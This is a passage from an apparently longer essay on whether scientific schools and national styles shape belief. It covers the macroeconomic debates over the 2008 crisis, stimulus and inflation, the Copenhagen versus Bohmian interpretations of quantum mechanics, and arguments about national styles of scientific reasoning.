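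A later vote by the same panel is slight evidence that place may still matter for questions closer to the original dispute. The Kent A. Clark Center's *Expectations, Policy and Growth* reports the answers of 36 economists who were asked whether rational expectations best fit the evidence on how monetary policy works in the short run. Six agreed, nine disagreed and 15 were uncertain. Five of the six who agreed worked at Chicago or Stanford, which Gordon and Dahl name among the departments with a conservative reputation. With so few people, this could easily be chance, and most of the panel's members at those two universities did not agree with the statement.

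### The financial crisis of 2008

When banks failed and house prices collapsed in 2008, economists blamed each other. Krugman accused the profession of mistaking beautiful mathematics for truth. Cochrane, in *How Did Paul Krugman Get It So Wrong?*, replied that Krugman had no interesting ideas about the crisis and had smeared his colleagues with quotations taken out of context. *A Preliminary History of Economics at MIT, 1940-1972* notes that many newspaper columns then revived the labels "freshwater" and "saltwater", which economists thought had fallen out of use.

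The few economists who foresaw trouble came from both sides. Robert Shiller at Yale warned for years that house prices might fall. Raghuram Rajan, who taught at Chicago, told a conference in 2005 that banks and investors were taking dangerous risks. Almost everyone there mocked him, including Lawrence Summers of Harvard, who called the warning misguided.

Cochrane thinks it is unfair to blame economists for failing to predict the crash. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, which Eugene Fama developed at Chicago, prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can reliably forecast them. Cochrane argues that Shiller may have been right once, but people had previously trusted Alan Greenspan, the head of the Federal Reserve, because he had also made several good forecasts. This is a reasonable defense against the complaint that nobody predicted when the crash would happen,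 but a weaker answer to Rajan, who could warn about growing risks without predicting prices.

Neither side's standard models could account for such a crisis. Real business cycle theorists attributed recessions to changes in technology, and New Keynesians mostly assumed that financial markets worked well. Krugman admits that he and others could produce a slump of this size in New Keynesian models only by adding an unexplained fall in private spending, which he calls a fudge factor.

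But economists on both sides had studied parts of the problem. Ben Bernanke of Princeton and Mark Gertler of NYU had shown how businesses that lose collateral cannot borrow, which deepens a recession. Cochrane lists others who had studied the causes of bank runs, including Douglas Diamond, Rajan and Anil Kashyap, all at Chicago. Bernanke and Diamond later shared a Nobel Prize for their work on banks. Most macroeconomists, however, had not made these ideas central to their account of recessions, so the crisis counts against both schools about equally.

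### The 2009 stimulus

The Federal Reserve normally fights recessions by cutting interest rates. This time it cut them from 5.25% to almost zero, and the economy kept shrinking. In February 2009 Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, with roughly $800 billion of tax cuts and spending. Keynes had recommended government spending in this situation, but many freshwater economists were appalled by the act.

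The two sides disagreed about the multiplier, the number of dollars by which total output rises when the government spends one more dollar. In the simplest Keynesian model, each dollar the government spends becomes someone's income, and that person spends a fraction c of it, which becomes someone else's income. The total is

1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c)

If c is a third, the multiplier is 1.5. Krugman cited roughly the same estimate in January 2009, in a calculation reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Economists discuss the impact of the stimulus on our recession* (2009). A tax cut raises output less in this model because people save part of it before any spending begins. With the same c, a dollar of tax cuts raises output by c/(1 − c), or 50 cents.

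Cochrane's reply relied on a theorem by Robert Barro called Ricardian equivalence. If the government borrows $1,000 for each household, it will eventually have to tax households to repay the debt. Households that foresee this will save an extra $1,000 now to pay the tax, so borrowing has no more effect than taxing them immediately. Cochrane agrees that the theorem's assumptions are not literally true, but he thinks the multiplier is "most likely negative" once the theory accounts for income taxes discouraging work.

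If households behave as Barro assumed, the multiplier in the simple Keynesian model falls from 1.5 to 1, because a dollar of spending adds $1.50 to output and the dollar of taxes that pays for it subtracts $0.50. The multiplier could be negative if future taxes also discourage people enough from working and investing, but only evidence can settle whether they do.

Cochrane had also said that nobody had taught Keynesian ideas to graduate students since the 1960s. Krugman answered that Princeton, MIT and Harvard taught them. Cochrane was at least partly right. *The Keynesian Method, Complexity, and the Training of Economists* (Colander, 2009) reports interviews with graduate students at top American departments, who said their main macroeconomics course had nothing to do with Keynes. A student at MIT, supposedly a saltwater stronghold, said monetary and fiscal policy were not abstract enough.

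In February 2012 the University of Chicago's panel voted on whether unemployment at the end of 2010 was lower because of the stimulus. According to the Kent A. Clark Center, which publishes the results, 80% agreed and 4% disagreed, and most of the others did not answer. Only 46% agreed that the benefits would exceed the costs, including the cost of future taxes, while 12% disagreed and 27% were uncertain.

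The panel voted again in 2014. *Economists Agree 2009 Stimulus Lifted Economy* (2014) reports that 36 of the 37 respondents thought the stimulus had lowered unemployment. Chicago Booth (2014) notes that opinions had changed little, although the share who strongly agreed had risen by 10 percentage points and the panel had gained and lost a few members.

Equitable Growth's *Well, a Nice-to-See Consensus on Fiscal Stimulus…* (2014) identifies the dissenters in 2012 as Caroline Hoxby and Edward Lazear, both at Stanford, and the dissenter in 2014 as Alberto Alesina of Harvard, who had agreed two years earlier. None was at Chicago, where the nicknames would lead readers to expect dissent. Kashyap, who was at Chicago, agreed both times but pointed out that lowering unemployment at all was a very low bar.

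Scott Sumner, a critic of the stimulus who writes for Econlib, objected that the panel included too few Chicago-type economists and that few of its members specialized in the subject. Even so, he guessed that at least 80% of economists in any fair survey would have agreed. His main argument was that if Congress had done nothing, the Federal Reserve might have acted more aggressively, and unemployment might have been just as low. This is hard to rule out, because nobody can observe what the Federal Reserve would have done.

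The vote shows only what economists believed. Ramey (2019), in *Ten Years after the Financial Crisis*, reviewed a decade of new research and found that most estimates of the average spending multiplier lie between 0.6 and 1. At those values, $100 billion of government spending raises output by $60 billion to $100 billion, while private spending stays the same or falls by up to $40 billion. The range is well above Cochrane's negative number and below the 1.5 that Krugman used.

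A multiplier in this range does not clearly support Keynes either. In some freshwater models, government spending raises output because people expect higher taxes, feel poorer and work more. In a comment on his 2014 vote, published by the Kent A. Clark Center, Robert Shimer of Chicago wrote that the evidence for Keynesian explanations was weak but the multiplier should still be positive. Ramey's estimates for taxes are harder to reconcile with the simple Keynesian model, which predicts that a dollar of tax cuts raises output less than a dollar of spending. In her estimates, tax cuts seem to raise output more than spending does, by $2 to $3 per dollar.

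But these are averages, and Keynesians claimed only that spending is especially powerful when interest rates are stuck near zero. Ramey finds that multipliers fall outside the usual range in some circumstances, and she describes the effect of the 2009 stimulus as debated. The average is therefore stronger evidence against a multiplier of 1.5 in ordinary times than against Krugman's argument about 2009.

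### Inflation after the pandemic

In March 2021 Congress passed a further $1.9 trillion of pandemic relief. American consumer prices then rose by about 9% in the year to June 2022, the fastest increase in four decades. The loudest argument about the relief and inflation was among saltwater economists. Summers and Olivier Blanchard, who had spent much of his career at MIT, had warned early in 2021 that so much spending would overheat the economy. Krugman expected any inflation to be brief, and later admitted he was wrong. Some freshwater economists, including Cochrane, also blamed government borrowing, so economists' opinions on the subject had little to do with their school.

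Summers and Blanchard were right that inflation would rise, but apparently wrong about much of the reason. They had worried that employers would compete for scarce workers, which would push up wages and then prices. *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2025) estimated how prices, wages and expected inflation had affected one another, and found that most of the surge came from price increases that wages could not explain, such as those caused by expensive energy and shortages of goods. The finding is more convincing because it counts against Blanchard's earlier explanation.

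The relief spending may still have added to inflation. When factories and ports are already working at full capacity, extra demand for goods raises prices without first raising wages, and the model would count some of that as a price shock. Bernanke and Blanchard found that the effects of a tight labor market were smaller than those of price shocks but lasted longer, so they thought inflation would not come fully under control until demand for workers fell closer to supply. In 2022 Summers said beating inflation would take years of unemployment above 5%. By the end of 2023 inflation had fallen to between 3% and 4%, and unemployment had stayed below 4% all year.

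### Which ideas lasted

The freshwater economists of the 1970s were geographically concentrated, and their rivals adopted much of what they taught. Blanchard, Cherrier and colleagues (2022) credit a 1972 paper by Lucas with starting a movement that changed professional standards in macroeconomics. In *The Legacy of Trailblazing Economist Robert Lucas*, Horan quotes Mankiw, a New Keynesian with no loyalty to Chicago, as calling Lucas the most influential macroeconomist of the last quarter of the 20th century. Lucas argued that changing a policy also changes what people expect, and therefore how they behave. When the Chicago panel voted on this claim, 35 of 36 agreed, and David Autor of MIT asked whether it had ever been controversial.

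The evidence went against the claim that expected monetary policy has no effect on output. In 1979 the Federal Reserve announced it would bring down inflation and then raised interest rates sharply. If prices had been flexible and people had believed the announcement, output should hardly have changed. Instead, unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982. Freshwater economists could reply that the public had not believed the Federal Reserve, so this was not a clean test. But few economists now doubt that central banks can cause a recession.

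The claim that recessions are just sensible responses to slower technological progress also failed. It is hard to identify a technological setback that could explain the 2008 recession. But New Keynesians still build models with sticky prices using the methods that Kydland and Prescott introduced. Saltwater economists were wrong too, as 2008 showed, to be confident that the Federal Reserve could deal with any recession by cutting interest rates.

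Economists still disagree about how large the multiplier is when interest rates are near zero, how much the relief spending contributed to inflation, and how closely people's expectations match the rational ideal. The last disagreement is partly about what counts as a test. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* complains that Lucas treated rational expectations as a requirement for any science of macroeconomics rather than a simplification that data might contradict. If that is fair, no evidence could have changed his mind. Kashyap, who voted against the idea, gave another reason the question remains unsettled. He thought rational expectations were the right place to start, but said it is very hard to tell with existing models whether the firms that set prices are looking forward or back.

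## The Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics

The Copenhagen interpretation began with a small group in Denmark and Germany in the 1920s and is the most popular account of what the equations of quantum mechanics describe. Physicists still disagree about this after a century, even though they have excellent data on atoms and electrons and use the same equations to predict their behavior. Macroeconomists, by contrast, disagree partly because their data are too poor to settle the argument.

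### The measurement problem

Suppose a physicist fires electrons one at a time at a plate with two narrow slits. Each electron that passes through makes a single dot on a screen behind the plate. After thousands of electrons, the dots form stripes, with dark gaps where almost none land. Waves that pass through two slits make the same pattern, because they reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others.

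Physicists calculate the pattern from a wave function, which Erwin Schrödinger introduced in 1926. That year Max Born added the rule that the square of the wave's size gives the probability of finding the electron at a particular place. If the waves from the two slits each have size 1 at some point on the screen, the relative probability there is 1² = 1 with one slit open. With both open, it is (1 + 1)² = 4 if the waves arrive in step and (1 − 1)² = 0 if they arrive exactly out of step. If physicists add a detector to see which slit each electron uses, the stripes disappear and the probability is 1 + 1 = 2.

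If Schrödinger's equation always applies, the electron's wave is spread out when it reaches the screen and never shrinks to a dot. Applying the equation to the screen as well only produces a combination of all the possible dots. In 1935 Schrödinger imagined a cat whose survival depended on whether an atom decayed, and pointed out that the equation would lead to a combination of a living cat and a dead one. The measurement problem is to explain why people always see a single dot, and a cat that is either alive or dead. The usual remedy is to add a second rule, that measuring something makes its wave function collapse to a single result, but this rule does not define what counts as a measurement.

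### Copenhagen and Göttingen

Niels Bohr opened his institute in Copenhagen in 1921, and dozens of young foreign physicists came to work there. The institute had close ties to Max Born's group at Göttingen. Wolfgang Pauli and Werner Heisenberg worked for Born and then for Bohr. In 1925 Heisenberg, Born and Pascual Jordan developed the first complete version of quantum mechanics. By 1928 Heisenberg was a professor in Leipzig and Pauli in Zurich, where they trained their own students.

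These men agreed that quantum mechanics was complete, so no hidden fact about an electron decides where it will land. They agreed less on other points. Born cared most about probability, which he thought no future refinement of the theory could remove. Heisenberg showed that the more sharply an electron's position is defined, the less sharply its momentum can be. He believed that an observer causes an abrupt change in the wave function by registering a result, and that "objective reality" has no obvious meaning for atoms. Pauli also thought physics had to give up the ideal of an observer detached from what he observes.

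In Bohr's view, which he called complementarity, an experiment designed to measure a particle's position cannot also measure its momentum, so physicists need both descriptions but can never use them together. He also thought physicists had to describe their instruments and results in ordinary, classical terms to tell each other what they had found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Copenhagen Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* quotes him insisting that an observer cannot influence what happens once the experiment is set up.

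Howard (2004), in *Who Invented the “Copenhagen Interpretation”?*, calls the idea of a single Copenhagen view a postwar myth. He finds that Bohr never mentioned collapse and gave the observer's mind no special role. Heisenberg did both, and in 1955 he named the mixture of his ideas and Bohr's the "Copenhagen interpretation". Howard suggests that Heisenberg wanted to rejoin Bohr's circle after the two fell out in 1941, when Heisenberg visited occupied Copenhagen as a leader of Germany's nuclear research. Critics such as the philosopher Karl Popper then found the combined version a convenient target.

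The motive is a guess, but the dates support Howard's main point. According to the encyclopedia, opponents invented the label and Heisenberg never used it. The second claim seems to be mistaken, since Howard quotes the label from Heisenberg's 1955 essay. Howard accepts that the group shared a "Copenhagen spirit" and defended quantum mechanics as complete. Completeness counts as the school's central claim because it was the one opponents disputed.

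### The dissenters

The best-known opponents, Albert Einstein, Schrödinger and Louis de Broglie, had helped create quantum theory but belonged to neither Bohr's institute nor Born's. Loewer (1998), in *Copenhagen versus Bohmian Interpretations of Quantum Theory*, quotes a 1928 letter in which Einstein called the new orthodoxy "a gentle pillow for the true believer". In 1935 Einstein and two colleagues considered a pair of particles whose measurement results always match, even when the particles are far apart. A physicist who measures one can therefore predict the result for the other. If the measurement cannot affect the distant particle, they argued, that particle must have had the property all along, and the wave function omits it.

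At a conference in Brussels in 1927, de Broglie proposed a definite alternative, in which electrons are always particles with exact positions and a "pilot wave" steers them. Pauli objected that the idea failed for certain collisions. De Broglie answered badly and soon joined the Copenhagen side.

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what he took to be a proof that no theory of hidden values could work. He assumed that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its hidden value must be the sum of their hidden values. Quantum mechanics requires this of averages, but it need not hold in each case. An electron's spin always comes out as +1 or −1 in suitable units, whichever direction a physicist measures. The quantity for a diagonal direction is the sum of the horizontal and vertical ones divided by √2. But adding +1 or −1 to +1 or −1 and dividing by √2 gives 0 or about ±1.41,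 never ±1. Von Neumann's assumption therefore rules out hidden values by itself.

The philosopher Grete Hermann, who had trained as a mathematician at Göttingen, criticized the proof in the 1930s, but hardly anyone noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics*, written by a supporter of the pilot wave, reports that physicists and philosophers almost universally accepted von Neumann's conclusion. Much as with the Italian geometers, an authority's faulty proof went unchecked for years.

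### Bohm's theory

The American physicist David Bohm revived the pilot wave in 1952 and answered Pauli's objection. In his theory the wave always obeys Schrödinger's equation and never collapses. A second equation gives each particle's velocity:

v = j/ρ

Here ρ is the probability density at the particle's position, and j is the rate at which probability flows past that point. Particles therefore move with the flow of probability. If their starting positions follow Born's rule, their later positions do too, so the theory predicts the same stripes. Each electron goes through one slit, while its wave goes through both and steers it away from the dark gaps. The dots look random only because nobody knows exactly where each electron started.

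Few physicists welcomed Bohm's theory. Einstein, who might have been expected to like it, called it "too cheap". Léon Rosenfeld, Bohr's close collaborator, called it obscurantism, and the editors of *Nature* dropped an article by Bohm after Rosenfeld objected. *Acquitting a Physicist Accused of "Obscurantism"*, in EPJ H, summarizes a 2023 study by Andrea Oldofredi, who concludes from Bohm's letters that the bias against him was mostly unscientific and that many critics had not properly read the theory.

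Politics certainly harmed Bohm, a former Communist who left for Brazil in 1951 during the American campaign against Communists. But anticommunism cannot explain the fiercest attacks on his theory, which came from Rosenfeld, a Marxist. There were also scientific reasons to doubt the theory, because it added an equation without adding a testable prediction, and Bohm never produced the version he had promised that was compatible with relativity.

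### Accident or culture

The physicist and philosopher James Cushing argued in a 1994 book that the Copenhagen interpretation won largely because it came first. If de Broglie had been able to answer Pauli's objections in 1927, and if physicists had known then that distant particles can be connected in ways Einstein thought impossible, they might have adopted his pilot-wave theory. They would then have had little reason to replace it with something more obscure.

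Loewer, who reviewed the book, finds this history informative but disagrees with Cushing's apparent conclusion that Bohm's theory and the Copenhagen view are evenly matched. He thinks Bohm's theory "wins hands down" in a straight choice between the two, because it is clear and the Copenhagen view is vague about what counts as a measurement. He also corrects Cushing's suggestion that Bohm's theory predicts how long a particle spends inside a barrier and standard theory does not. Bohm's theory does assign such a time, but both theories predict the same measurement results.

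Cushing's alternative history is plausible but hard to test. By 1928 physicists were already combining quantum mechanics with relativity, which is awkward to do with the pilot wave, so an early lead for the pilot-wave theory might not have lasted. His argument is more convincing for the decades after 1952. By then physicists had learned quantum mechanics from textbooks that taught the Copenhagen interpretation, and working physicists had little reason to switch to a rival that gave the same answers.

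The historian Paul Forman proposed another explanation in 1971. He argued that the culture of Weimar Germany made its physicists welcome the loss of causality. After the defeat of 1918, many educated Germans distrusted science and its picture of a world governed by mechanical causes. Forman thought physicists adapted to this hostility by renouncing strict causality before their own work gave them enough reason to.

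The main objection is that physicists already had reasons from physics itself to doubt causality. In 1913, five years before the Weimar Republic was founded, Bohr, a Dane visiting Manchester, published a model of the atom in which electrons jump between orbits at unpredictable moments. The model failed for most atoms more complicated than hydrogen, which convinced leading physicists that they needed something more radical. Einstein also lived in Berlin throughout the 1920s and kept defending causality.

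Forman may still be right that some physicists were too eager. In 1924 Bohr and two colleagues proposed that energy is conserved only on average, which went further than the evidence required. German culture may have affected how readily physicists considered such ideas, but it could not make up for a failed test. Experiments refuted the proposal within about a year, and Bohr gave it up.

### What Bell's theorem rules out

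In 1964 John Bell, a physicist from Northern Ireland, found a way to test Einstein's argument about distant particles. Suppose a source sends pairs of photons to two detectors far apart, each with a filter that can be set at 0°, 60° or 120°. When the two filters are at the same angle, either both photons pass or neither does.

If neither detector can influence the other, each pair must carry matching instructions for all three angles, such as "pass, pass, stop". With three angles and two possible answers, at least two answers must be the same. So when the filters are set at random to two different angles, the photons should agree at least a third of the time. In quantum mechanics, the chance of agreement is the squared cosine of the angle between the filters, which is only a quarter for 60° or 120°.

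Experiments have consistently supported quantum mechanics, using a version of Bell's argument that allows for imperfect equipment. Early experiments left loopholes. For example, the photons they detected might not have been representative of all the photons emitted. In 2015, three teams each closed the main loopholes in a single experiment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Entangled states* (2022) announced a Nobel Prize for experiments that established that Bell's limit is violated.

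These results rule out local hidden variables, meaning instructions that the particles carry with them and that nothing far away can affect. They refute the kind of theory Einstein wanted. They do not rule out Bohm's nonlocal theory, in which the velocity of one particle can depend instantly on what happens to another far away, although nobody can use this to send a message.

Many physicists nevertheless cited Bell's theorem as disproving all hidden variables. Bell had arrived at the theorem by studying Bohm's theory, and he was that theory's leading advocate for decades. He wrote that in Bohm's papers he "saw the impossible done". Loewer points out that collapse is not local either, since measuring one particle instantly changes the description of its partner. So non-locality is a poor reason to prefer Copenhagen to Bohm's theory.

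A more recent experiment shows how hard it is to tell the theories apart. *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis, 2025) describes how the researchers sent light, which behaves like particles with mass in their apparatus, into a region it lacked the energy to cross. They inferred its speed from how much leaked into a parallel channel, because slower particles have more time to leak. The result was thousands of kilometers per second, but according to Bohm's equation the particles should be almost at rest.

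In *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"* (2025), Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet replied that Klaers and colleagues had calculated this "speed" from the amount of light at each point, which Bohm's theory predicts correctly. They think the number reflects how quickly two wave patterns fade and has little to do with motion. Klaers and colleagues accept that the amounts of light match the theory's predictions. They now object only to Bohm's equation for velocity and offer a variant with faster particles that fits the same data. Neither side claims that standard quantum mechanics and Bohm's theory predict different readings.

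### What physicists believe now

*Nature* surveyed researchers for the centenary of quantum mechanics in 2025, and Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reprints the results. More than 1,100 people replied, mostly physicists. The Copenhagen interpretation was the favorite of 36%. Another 17% chose epistemic views, in which the wave function describes only what someone knows. Many worlds, in which every possible result happens in its own branch of the universe, had 15%, and Bohm's theory had 7%. Only 24% thought their favorite was correct, while the rest considered it adequate or useful.

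Support for Copenhagen varied with the kind of work respondents did. Almost half of experimentalists chose it, compared with 33% of theorists and 20% of people who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of the subject. Close study may weaken belief in it, but people who already dislike it are also more likely to take up that research. Support varied little with where respondents had worked. Copenhagen's supporters also disagreed about what it means, which fits Howard's argument. Among them, 29% called the wave function real and 63% called it information about probabilities.

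*Nature* emailed over 15,000 researchers and most did not reply, so those who care about the question may be overrepresented. But other surveys of physicists in general give similar figures for Copenhagen. *Has Anything Changed?* (Jedlička, Kos and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier surveys, and *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports an open online poll by *Physics Magazine*.

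| Survey | Replies | Copenhagen | Bohm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland workshop, 1997 | 48 | 27% | 8% |
| Bielefeld conference, 2013 | 76 | 4% | 63% |
| Physicists at eight universities, 2016 | 149 | 39% | 2% |
| *Nature*, 2025 | over 1,100 | 36% | 7% |
| *Physics Magazine*, 2025 | 1,675 | 36% | 6% |

The organizers of the Bielefeld conference, "Quantum Theory Without Observers", had mostly invited people who disliked Copenhagen, so opinion there would have made it seem that Bohm's interpretation had won. Jedlička and colleagues suggest that Copenhagen's steady lead elsewhere owes much to teaching, because most students learn it and those who never specialize have little reason to reconsider it.

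### Why the question is still open

The Copenhagen physicists were a geographically concentrated school for only a few years. Their view spread through their students and textbooks, and after the Second World War the US government generously funded physicists to use quantum mechanics rather than to study what it meant. The view's spread beyond Copenhagen is therefore weak evidence that it was right.

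Successful experiments have not confirmed the school's central claim either. Outsiders had overwhelming evidence for Schrödinger's equation and Born's rule, but Bohm's theory contains the equation and reproduces the rule. Each successful prediction was equally likely whether Bohm or Bohr was right, so no number of them favors one over the other. Bohm disproved the stronger claim, that nobody could ever add hidden variables to quantum mechanics, by adding them. Whether such variables exist remains unresolved.

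Some rivals are easier to test. Around 4% of *Nature*'s respondents favored theories in which wave functions collapse by themselves, more quickly for larger objects. These theories change Schrödinger's equation slightly, so experimenters can look for the difference by checking whether ever larger objects show stripes like those of the electrons. If the stripes faded at some size and nothing else explained it, that would count against both Bohm's theory and many worlds, because neither allows real collapse. If the stripes kept appearing, experimenters would rule out more of the collapse theories but still could not choose between Bohr and Bohm.

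## Whether nations have their own styles of scientific reasoning

Forman's account of Weimar physics and Oreskes's account of American geology both explain scientists' beliefs partly by the country they worked in. Some historians go further and speak of national styles, meaning ways of reasoning or standards of proof typical of one country's scientists.

People who discuss national styles often fail to separate three claims: that countries study different topics, that they organize research differently, and that they accept different standards of proof. Few people would dispute the first two. But if standards of proof differed, the same evidence could settle a question in Paris and leave it open in London, and scientific truth would seem to vary by country.

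Some national differences in science were to be expected before the 20th century. *History of science in a national context* points out that once Latin fell out of use, most scientists wrote in their own language, mainly for friends and compatriots. According to the historian Maurice Crosland, the Paris Academy of Sciences closely controlled French research in the 18th and early 19th centuries, while provincial amateurs were much more prominent in Britain. These differences were in communication and organization, so French and British chemists could still have agreed about what proved a claim.

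### Duhem's English and French minds

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early 1900s that reasoning itself differed between nations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* describes his contrast between an "English" mind, which is broad but shallow and enjoys concrete detail, and a "French" mind, which is narrow but deep and prefers a few abstract principles. He complained that English physicists thought understanding something meant building a model of it, and that they would happily use two incompatible models of the same law.

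Duhem's main target was James Clerk Maxwell, the Scottish physicist whose equations describe electricity, magnetism and light. Maxwell had proposed that a changing electric field produces magnetism, as an ordinary current does. Duhem objected that no experiment had required this. He thought physicists should add a new quantity only after trying hard to explain the facts without it.

This was a real disagreement about standards of evidence, but it did not divide physicists for long. Maxwell's equations implied that electric waves could travel through space, and the German physicist Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in the late 1880s. Hertz said the essential part of Maxwell's theory was the equations. Duhem wanted a better justification for them and found one in the work of another German, Hermann von Helmholtz. Physicists in three countries accepted the same equations, though they disagreed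 about how to justify them.

Duhem applied his labels regardless of nationality. His model of the English mind was Napoleon, to whom he devoted five pages, according to *Duhem esprit anglais esprit continental* (2013), and his ideal French mind was Newton's. The encyclopedia defends the labels as analytic categories, which seems fair, but Newton's example suggests that they describe individuals better than countries.

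### Duhem's wartime lectures

In October 1914, 93 German scholars and artists, including the physicists Max Planck and Philipp Lenard, signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct in the war. French scientists responded by attacking German science, as Kleinert describes in *Von der Science allemande zur Deutschen Physik* (1978). Duhem gave four lectures on German science in Bordeaux early in 1915.

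In *La science allemande*, Duhem (1915) held that Germans excel at long chains of careful deduction but often lack the good sense to choose the right starting points. His main example was the Berlin mathematician Karl Weierstrass, whose school repaired many faulty proofs. But by Duhem's own account, the demand for rigor was not especially German. He acknowledged that the Frenchman Augustin Cauchy had begun the repairs, that the Norwegian Niels Abel had supplied an essential tool, and that the German Felix Klein had protested against taking rigor too far.

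Duhem also changed his description of the French. He had first described them as more logical than the English, with what the philosopher Blaise Pascal called the spirit of geometry, but when he compared them with the Germans, he gave them the intuition he had previously assigned to the English. The encyclopedia reconciles the two descriptions by placing French science midway between German logic and English intuition. That is consistent, but it favors Duhem's own country by giving it the best balance.

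Duhem was more careful than most of his colleagues. He accepted that both talents occur in both countries, only in different proportions, and that the greatest scientists show no national character. *Pierre Duhem as Propagandist* quotes his view that French and German science should each find in the other "its indispensable complement". He still ranked them, comparing the French to architects and the Germans to masons. Some French scientists rejected the idea of national styles. Kleinert quotes the physiologist E. Gley, who called it nonsense to speak of German or French science.

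### Relativity and "German physics"

Einstein's theory of relativity implies that no object can be accelerated to the speed of light. Duhem thought this idea offended common sense and would appeal to Germans. The French biologist Pierre-Jean Achalme compared relativity to cubism and called quantum theory a mathematical delirium.

From about 1920, some Germans also complained that the theories were overly mathematical and contrary to common sense, but they called them Jewish and un-German. At a rally in Berlin, opponents compared relativity to Dadaism. Duhem had found the same theory typically German five years earlier, so the national label probably reflected whom the critics disliked more than how physicists had reached the theory.

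Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won Nobel Prizes for experimental work, led a movement for "German physics". Stark (1934) wrote in *Respect for Facts and Aptitude for Exact Observation* that science is "just as national as art" and that leading posts should go only to "nationally-conscious German men". The Nazi government had already made him head of the national institute for physics and technology. In *A big day for science*, Lenard welcomed the appointment as a break with "Einsteinian thinking".

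The movement explained away counterexamples. Stark claimed that Jews were poor at discovery, but Hertz, whose father came from a Jewish family, had discovered electric waves. Stark suggested that Hertz owed his talent to his German mother. Planck, Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger were not Jewish but did the kind of theoretical work that Stark disliked, so the movement called them pupils of Jews and Jews in spirit. Time's *Stark Statement* summarizes a 1938 article in *Nature* in which Stark divided physicists into "pragmatic" ones, who start from experiments, and "dogmatic" ones, who start from their own ideas, and again tied the difference to race.

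Even these men did not say that truth varies by nation. In *German Physics*, Lenard (1936) defined truth as what corresponds to a reality independent of our minds, but he thought Germans were better at finding it. By that standard the movement failed, because experiments in many countries supported relativity and quantum theory. Achalme had mocked the idea that packets of energy have mass, and Kleinert notes that experimenters later confirmed the idea several times. After the war, according to Physics Today's *Johannes Stark* (2015), a denazification court classed Stark as a major offender and gave him a four-year sentence, later suspended.

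### Styles that cross borders

In 1935, Ludwik Fleck, a Polish microbiologist, offered a better way to think about styles. He argued that people who regularly exchange ideas form a "thought collective" and share a "thought style", a set of assumptions that they learn in training and rarely notice. His main example was the Wassermann blood test for syphilis. By his account, the test at first detected at most 15–20% of confirmed cases, but 70–90% after many laboratories had adjusted the procedure and learned to read the results.

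Fleck's collectives could be as small as two people talking or as large as an international specialty. Blood specialists in Berlin and Warsaw could share a style that a surgeon in the next building did not. Their shared training could also improve their judgment, unlike the training of the N-ray observers, because they could check the test's results against patients' known illnesses.

The historian Alistair Crombie identified six styles in European science: proof from axioms, experiment, building models by analogy, classification, statistics, and explaining things by their history. The philosopher Ian Hacking added that a new style makes new questions possible and provides the means to answer them. Before people collected statistics, for example, nobody could have said what evidence would show that a country's suicide rate had risen by 10%.

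None of these styles belongs to a nation. A biologist may classify fossils, analyze their sizes statistically and reconstruct their ancestry in a single paper. Duhem's French and English minds look much like two styles on Crombie's list, proof from axioms and model building, and scientists anywhere can use both. Pellegrini cites a reading of Hacking as a partial relativist, because questions and ways of checking answers depend on the style. Even on that reading, a style is a method that anyone can learn.

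### German geneticists and Italian geometers

A historian who calls a style national has to show that it is common in one country and rarer elsewhere. *The Peculiarities of the Americans*, a 1991 article on when historians may speak of national styles, therefore begins with features that Western countries share. Comparing two countries is not enough, because the differences within each may be as large as the differences between them.

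In his 1993 book on German geneticists between 1900 and 1933, Jonathan Harwood found that many of them wanted genetics to explain how embryos develop and how species evolve, while most Americans concentrated on how parents pass genes to their offspring. He attributed this difference partly to how universities were organized. A German institute usually had one full professor, who was expected to know the whole subject, whereas growing American departments could hire specialists.

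But Harwood also found two styles within Germany. Alfred Kühn's group in Göttingen had what he called the comprehensive style, with the broad interests supposedly typical of Germans. Erwin Baur's group in Berlin had the pragmatic style. It worked mainly on inheritance and plant breeding, and in that respect resembled the Americans. A geneticist's research group was therefore a better guide to his style than the fact that he was German.

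The Italian algebraic geometers came closer to having a national standard of proof, though Castelnuovo was an exception. But their standard affected only how long mistakes lasted, since a counterexample to one of Severi's claims counted against the claim in Rome as much as elsewhere.

### Fixism and mobilism as styles

Pellegrini treats fixism and mobilism as thought styles, and he also finds them outside geology. He classes creationists as fixists and evolutionists as mobilists. He thinks mobilism won in geology partly because its supporters took up university posts and taught the next generation.

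His best evidence is a 1978 survey of American geologists. Only 22% had accepted continental drift before 1961, but about 87% had by 1977. Recent converts knew as little about the new research as determined opponents did, so reading the evidence cannot have persuaded most of them. Another study found that those who accepted drift in the late 1960s were mainly young.

But the survey also found that most geologists who knew the modern evidence well had accepted drift before 1970, as one would expect if specialists followed the evidence and other geologists followed the specialists. In that case, many of the 87% trusted someone else's judgment, so their agreement is much weaker evidence for drift than the same number of independent assessments would be. The figure does not show that the specialists were only following a habit of mind.

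A nation's general style of reasoning is also a poor guide to what its scientists think about particular questions. In the 1930s, most American geologists accepted that species evolve but rejected continental drift, the idea that continents move.

Pellegrini cites gravitational waves as an idea that won acceptance without evidence, and says nobody really doubted them for a century. This is not quite right, since Einstein doubted in 1936 that the waves existed, and observations of a pair of stars gave strong indirect evidence for them in the 1970s.

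### What publication data can measure

Researchers can now compare countries using millions of papers. In *The geopolitics of knowledge*, Vorobeva, Lenormand and colleagues (2026) calculated each discipline's share of each country's papers over more than five decades, leaving out papers with foreign co-authors. They then used two measures of how much these shares changed from year to year. The first is how much research shifted between disciplines. The second also accounts for how closely related the disciplines are, so a move from one branch of physics to another counts for less than a move from physics to sociology.

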